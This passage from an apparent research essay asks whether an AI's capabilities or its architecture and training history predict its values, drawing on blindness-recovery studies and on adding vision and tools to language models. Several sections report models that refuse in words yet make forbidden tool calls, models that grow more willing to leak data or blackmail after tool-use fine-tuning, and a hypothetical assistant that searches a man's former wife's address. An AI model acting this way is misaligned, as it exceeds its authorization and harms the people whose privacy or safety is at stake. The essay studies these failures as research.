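where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues calculated how closely their lists of utilities pointed in the same direction. Models that did better on a broad test of knowledge had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families.

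Unstable answers could produce part of this trend. Weaker models gave less consistent answers, and this noise hides agreement between models. For example, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between two options once their order is swapped. If two models' true preferences correlate at 0.9 but only half the variation in each set of measured utilities is real, the measured correlation will be about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 90% of the variation is real, it will be about 0.81. The models would seem to converge even though their preferences had not changed. Researchers could correct for this by estimating each model's utilities twice and checking how well the two sets agree.

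A model's forced choices may also differ from what it does or says elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The most capable models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the utilities predict choices. But GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it may deny such a preference if someone asks directly. It isn't obvious which answer better predicts how it would act.

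Even if the convergence is real, shared training text may explain it, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. Shared text may also explain why models' concepts agree. Developers also train the models to be similar kinds of assistants, and nearly all are transformers, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of network type. It is better evidence that starting weights have a limited effect on broad preferences when models train on a lot of relevant text. People often write about money, pets and politics, whereas a list of numbers contains only faint traces of a preference for cats.

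### Network type, starting weights and chance

Network type is part of architecture by any definition, but there is little evidence that it directly affects values. The image experiments measured recognition rather than values. In the subliminal learning experiments, preferences passed between Pythia and OLMo about as weakly as they did between Pythia models with different starting weights. Once the starting weights differed, also changing the network type seemed to make little difference.

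Starting weights also count as architecture, but only if they come before the experience in question. A student in a subliminal learning experiment starts with weights already shaped by training on a vast amount of text. When two models started with the same weights but were trained on their text in a different order, the median increase fell from 35 points to 6. That difference comes from the models' histories, so it is consistent with Randall's claim. When only the original random weights differed, the increase fell to 2 points, and this is the evidence against screening off.

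A random seed can change an agent's architecture, but it can also change the agent's experience. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment, the seed changed both the starting weights and the training mazes. It would normally also affect which moves an agent tried early on, much as the baby in Pope and Turner's example happened to sip the juice. If agents came to prefer gems or lines because of the mazes or those early moves, different experience led to different values, as shard theory predicts. If the starting weights were responsible, capabilities don't screen off architecture for these agents.

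A researcher could separate the effects of network type, starting weights and experience by training transformers and convolutional networks in the same mazes with the same rewards, using several sets of starting weights for each type. Repeating the training with new mazes and new random moves would show how much preferences vary through experience alone. After excluding agents that couldn't detect both objects, the researcher could measure how much of the remaining variation went with network type and how much with starting weights.

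## When sight, hearing or tools arrive after learning

The screening-off claim concerns the capabilities an agent had while its values were forming. Sometimes an agent gains a capability later, after many of those values have formed. A few people gain sight or hearing after years without it, and AI developers regularly add image input or tools to a model that learned most of what it knows from text.

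### Seeing what they had only felt

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked a question that Locke later made famous. Suppose a person born blind can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person gained sight, could they tell by looking which was which? To test this, researchers need people who were born with treatable blindness and are old enough to follow instructions. Such people are rare in rich countries, where doctors treat most curable blindness in infancy. Project Prakash, led by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, finds and treats them in India. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* describes lasting weaknesses in their sight, but also impressive visual skills in people who had been blind for years.

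In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and their colleagues reported how five of these patients, aged 8 to 17, did on a version of Molyneux's test. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within two days of the first operation, each patient examined a toy block and then picked the same block from a pair. They chose correctly 98% of the time when they touched all the blocks and 92% when they saw them all. When they touched the first block and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

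Three of the patients later retook the test with new blocks, and all three did well. Two had used their eyes for only five and seven days since the first test, with no training, but the third had used theirs for almost five months.

In *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, Clarke (2016) recounts the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the patients could have matched one seen block to another by comparing scattered colors and edges, without yet seeing either block as a whole object. They might then have failed the main test because they saw too poorly, even if sight and touch represent shape in the same way. Schwenkler and Kevin Connolly proposed using simpler shapes. Clarke replies that simpler shapes are also easier to identify by reasoning. A patient who sees four separate features could infer that they belong to the square without recognizing a square. Clarke mentions a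 man who said, two years after gaining sight, that he was still guessing at what he saw.

*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test in Ethiopia with two boys born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy matched shapes he touched to shapes he saw in 9 of 10 trials. Someone guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. This fits the idea that people learn the match quickly, but the researchers did not test the boys immediately after surgery. A third boy, who had been blind in only one eye, got 6 out of 10. He had presumably seen and handled objects all his life, so a score on this test may depend on more than experience with sight.

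Gaining sight late also left the first two boys unable to combine the views from their two eyes to see depth, while four of the five children who had recently developed a cataract in one eye could do this. "Can see" is therefore too broad a description for matching these children with others.

These tests measured recognition, but an experiment on chicks also involved a preference. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in darkness and gave them either smooth or bumpy objects to touch for 24 hours. When the chicks first saw light, those that had touched smooth objects were more likely to approach a smooth object than were those that had touched bumpy ones. An attachment formed by touch therefore affected which objects they approached by sight. But young chicks readily become attached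 to whatever they first meet, and human attachments may not carry over from one sense to another so easily.

### Hearing for the first time as an adult

A cochlear implant can let an adult who was born deaf hear for the first time. These adults usually learn to notice and recognize some sounds, but most understand much less speech than adults who learned to talk before they lost their hearing. Two people can therefore detect tones equally well but differ greatly in how much speech they understand, depending on when they first heard language.

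It is harder to establish whether gaining hearing late changes what people want. The implant users in the identity studies described earlier felt closer to hearing people than non-users did, but people who already felt that way may have been more likely to choose an implant.

A woman who starts going to parties after receiving a cochlear implant may always have wanted company and now find conversation easier to follow, or a year of enjoyable parties may have made her more sociable. Asking her before the operation how much she wanted to go to parties would help distinguish these explanations. If she remains indifferent to music, that may be weak evidence about her taste, because implants convey pitch poorly.

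### New options, untested values and new values

A capability that arrives after learning can affect an agent's choices in three ways. It can give the agent new options for acting on its existing values, it can reveal values that nobody had tested, and learning to use it can change the agent's values.

A text-only model that answers questions for an online shop might favor treating customers fairly and decline when someone asks for another customer's address. Suppose the shop then connects it to tools that issue refunds and search customer records. The model now refunds a woman with a broken lamp, whom it could previously only have told to write to the manager. It behaves differently because it has a new way to act on the same preference.

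The next day, a man asks where his former wife lives. The model searches the records for her address, then tells him that it can't share private information. Its training rewarded it for keeping addresses out of its answers but never included searches. A preference for protecting people's privacy would have earned those rewards, and so would a preference for not writing addresses, just as seeking the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same rewards in CoinRun. The search suggests that the model learned something narrower than its developers intended.

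Later, the shop trains the model on thousands of records of completed refunds and searches so that it uses its tools better. In every record, an assistant does what a customer asked, and this time the training changes the model's values by making it more willing to comply. It now writes out addresses it remembers, even in a conversation where it has no tools.

Taking the tool away can help separate these effects. If the model still behaves differently without it, the training must be responsible. A tool used only after training can have the first two effects but not the third, because running a model doesn't change its weights. Search results can still influence the rest of the conversation, and a developer may later train the model on a record of it. People learn as they use their senses, so someone who gains a new one could experience all three effects.

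### Adding sight to a language model

Developers often add sight to a language model by attaching two parts. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns a picture into lists of numbers. A connector converts these into the kind of lists that the language model uses for words. In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first trained only the connector, using 595,000 captioned pictures, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 80,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. This second stage changes weights that the model also uses for text, so it can affect more than how the model handles pictures. Other developers train the model on text and images together from the start.

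Tu and colleagues tested whether vision training affected moral judgment. They removed the encoder and connector afterward and gave the language models a written test of basic moral concepts:

| Language model | Correct before vision training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA2 | 45.8% | 65.4% |
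| LLaMA2-chat, trained on human feedback | 58.5% | 65.2% |

The models took the test without pictures, so new options can't explain the changes. Sight probably wasn't the main cause either, because training on only the text of the same examples produced most of the improvement. LLaMA and LLaMA2 had never learned to follow instructions, so some of their improvement may have come from learning how to answer questions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this stage of training also teaches a model conventions, such as how long an answer should be and how to respond to sensitive images. The test measures moral knowledge more than what a model would choose.

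Refusals are closer to choices. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, added vision to LLaMA-2 Chat after filtering harmful material out of the training data. The share of harmful written requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, although it performed about as well as before on ordinary language tasks. It also refused fewer harmless questions that sounded dangerous (19.6%, down from 68%), so it had become less cautious in general.

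This looks like the third effect, since these requests contained no pictures. Again, the effect may not require training on images. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on mathematics and medicine also made language models more likely to give harmful answers. To isolate the effect of sight, a researcher would have to compare vision training with an equal amount of further training on text.

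### The same dilemma in words and pictures

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed and present the same problem in different forms. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which an action would save some lives and sacrifice others. The models received each dilemma as text, as a picture containing the text, or as a caption they had written for that picture.

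When given text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time if acting would save one life for every ten lost, and 60% of the time if it would save ten for every one lost. When given pictures, it acted 30–35% of the time regardless of the ratio. LLaVA seldom acted when given text but almost always did when given pictures. Captions mostly produced the same pattern as text, so the extra detail in the pictures probably didn't cause the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

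Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like quick human intuition, which overrides more careful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models use numbers less well when they have to read them from a picture. All six could copy the text in the pictures accurately, but copying a number is easier than weighing it in a decision. A model that ignores how many people will die may have failed to use that number, whatever it values. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. None of the 15 models tested reasoned consistently when the same content appeared as text and as an image. Models also tended to be less consistent when their internal representations of the two forms were less alike.

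Pictures also introduce habits that can look like preferences. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) asked models to choose among lettered products on a shelf. The models favored products near the top of the image and those labeled A, and in some cases the label multiplied the odds of a product being chosen by 8.8. With these habits removed, the models' product preferences stayed stable across camera views but matched less closely between photographs and a written list.

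*ABHBench* (2026) found a larger shift. GPT-4.1 mini always chose a sacrifice in a set of written dilemmas and never did in an illustrated chapter of a video game. Nine of the 12 models tested behaved differently in the two settings, though not all in the same direction. But the settings differed in their stories as well as their pictures, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of sight alone.

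Earlier learning can also affect what a model reports seeing. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests on altered versions of well-known logos, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models' accuracy fell to 0.44% for car brands and 17.57% for shoe brands, apparently because they answered from what they already knew about the brands. An agent that gains a sense late may therefore interpret much of what it perceives through old expectations, and so get less new experience from that sense than an agent that learned with it from the start.

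### Declining in words and acting through a tool

A developer can give a model a tool without any training, by describing the tool in the text the model receives. To use it, the model writes a structured call that names the tool and gives details such as an order number. An ordinary program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Since the model writes the call just as it writes a reply, one might expect a model that declines a request in words to decline to write the call too.

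*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this with six leading models and simulated tools in fields such as law and finance. It measured how often a model had attempted a forbidden tool call when its final reply was a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of refusals for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorized, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

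Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the reply that followed all the tool calls, so some models may have looked up private data and then withheld it. That could reflect a real concern about disclosing private data but none about accessing it. In one case, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning, but still requested passwords on the grounds that the system's access controls would determine whether to release them.

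In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), the open models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. With tools, the models made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they refused in chat. The requests in the tool condition mentioned the tools explicitly, so the wording may explain part of this gap.

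Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Each model had a pattern of activity associated with refusing, and in four of the five this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its usual strength prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all rather than by making its calls safer. What the models had learned about refusing only partly influenced their actions.

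These are examples of the second effect, because the models' weights were the same with and without tools. They also show that a refusal in words is weak evidence of a general value. Training can sometimes make the value more general. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a small trial in which researchers trained models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, the models also made fewer harmful tool calls and kept their harmless behavior. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, made fewer harmful calls but stopped making some harmless ones.

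### When training on tools makes a model less careful

Developers often do train models to use tools, which makes the third effect possible. Hahm and colleagues trained three small models on harmless web tasks and tested them on harmful ones before and after. The last column below is the remainder, assuming that no task counted as both completed and refused:

| Model | | Harmful tasks completed | Refused | Neither |
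|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| | After | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| GLM-4-9B | Before | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| | After | 54% | 5% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| | After | 57% | 13% | 30% |

All three models completed many more harmful tasks, but apparently for different reasons. Llama's completion rate rose by 38 points, and its refusal rate fell by 24. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before, so they seem to have completed more harmful tasks because they had become better at completing tasks, which is the first or second effect. On these web tasks, only Llama's results suggest a change in values. On a separate test of harmful coding tasks, however, all three models refused less often after training on harmless code.

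*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in situations where it could leak information or blackmail someone to serve a goal. Training on records of tool use made both more common. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not help much, and even training on records that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%. The trained models showed no scheming on other tests, so the change seems to have been narrow.

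### The same abilities in a different order

If learning to use a capability can change values, two systems with equal abilities today may have different values because they acquired those abilities in a different order. Lee and colleagues' work includes a comparison of this kind. They gave copies of LLaMA-2 Chat the same vision data and the same safety data. One copy learned from both at once, and another learned vision first and safety afterward:

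| | Both at once | Vision, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful written requests | 44.8% | 0.7% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 21.2% | 73.2% |
| First vision test | 66.1 | 60.1 |
| Second vision test | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Third vision test | 61.2 | 2.0 |

The order greatly affected what the models refused. The copies performed similarly on two of the vision tests, but the second almost completely failed the third, so they were not equally capable. A researcher could improve the comparison by training the weaker copy on more pictures until it caught up, but that would change its training history again.

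A difference due to order doesn't contradict Randall's claim if the claim covers past abilities as well as present ones. But the claim is then less useful to AI developers, who can easily test what a model can do now but often can't reconstruct how an outside supplier trained it.

Architecture may still matter among systems with matched histories, because some learners may keep early values better than others while they acquire something new. Tu and colleagues' results hint at this. LLaMA2-chat's score on the moral test rose by 6.7 points when they let vision training change all of its weights, but by only 0.1 when they trained a small add-on instead. Both versions had the same training data, though the second was also somewhat worse at vision.

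A stronger test would use two types of network, each trained in both orders until all four systems could see and use tools equally well. If the order made the same difference in both types, training history would be enough to explain that difference. If one type kept its early refusals through vision training and the other lost them, architecture would help predict values even among systems with the same abilities and history.
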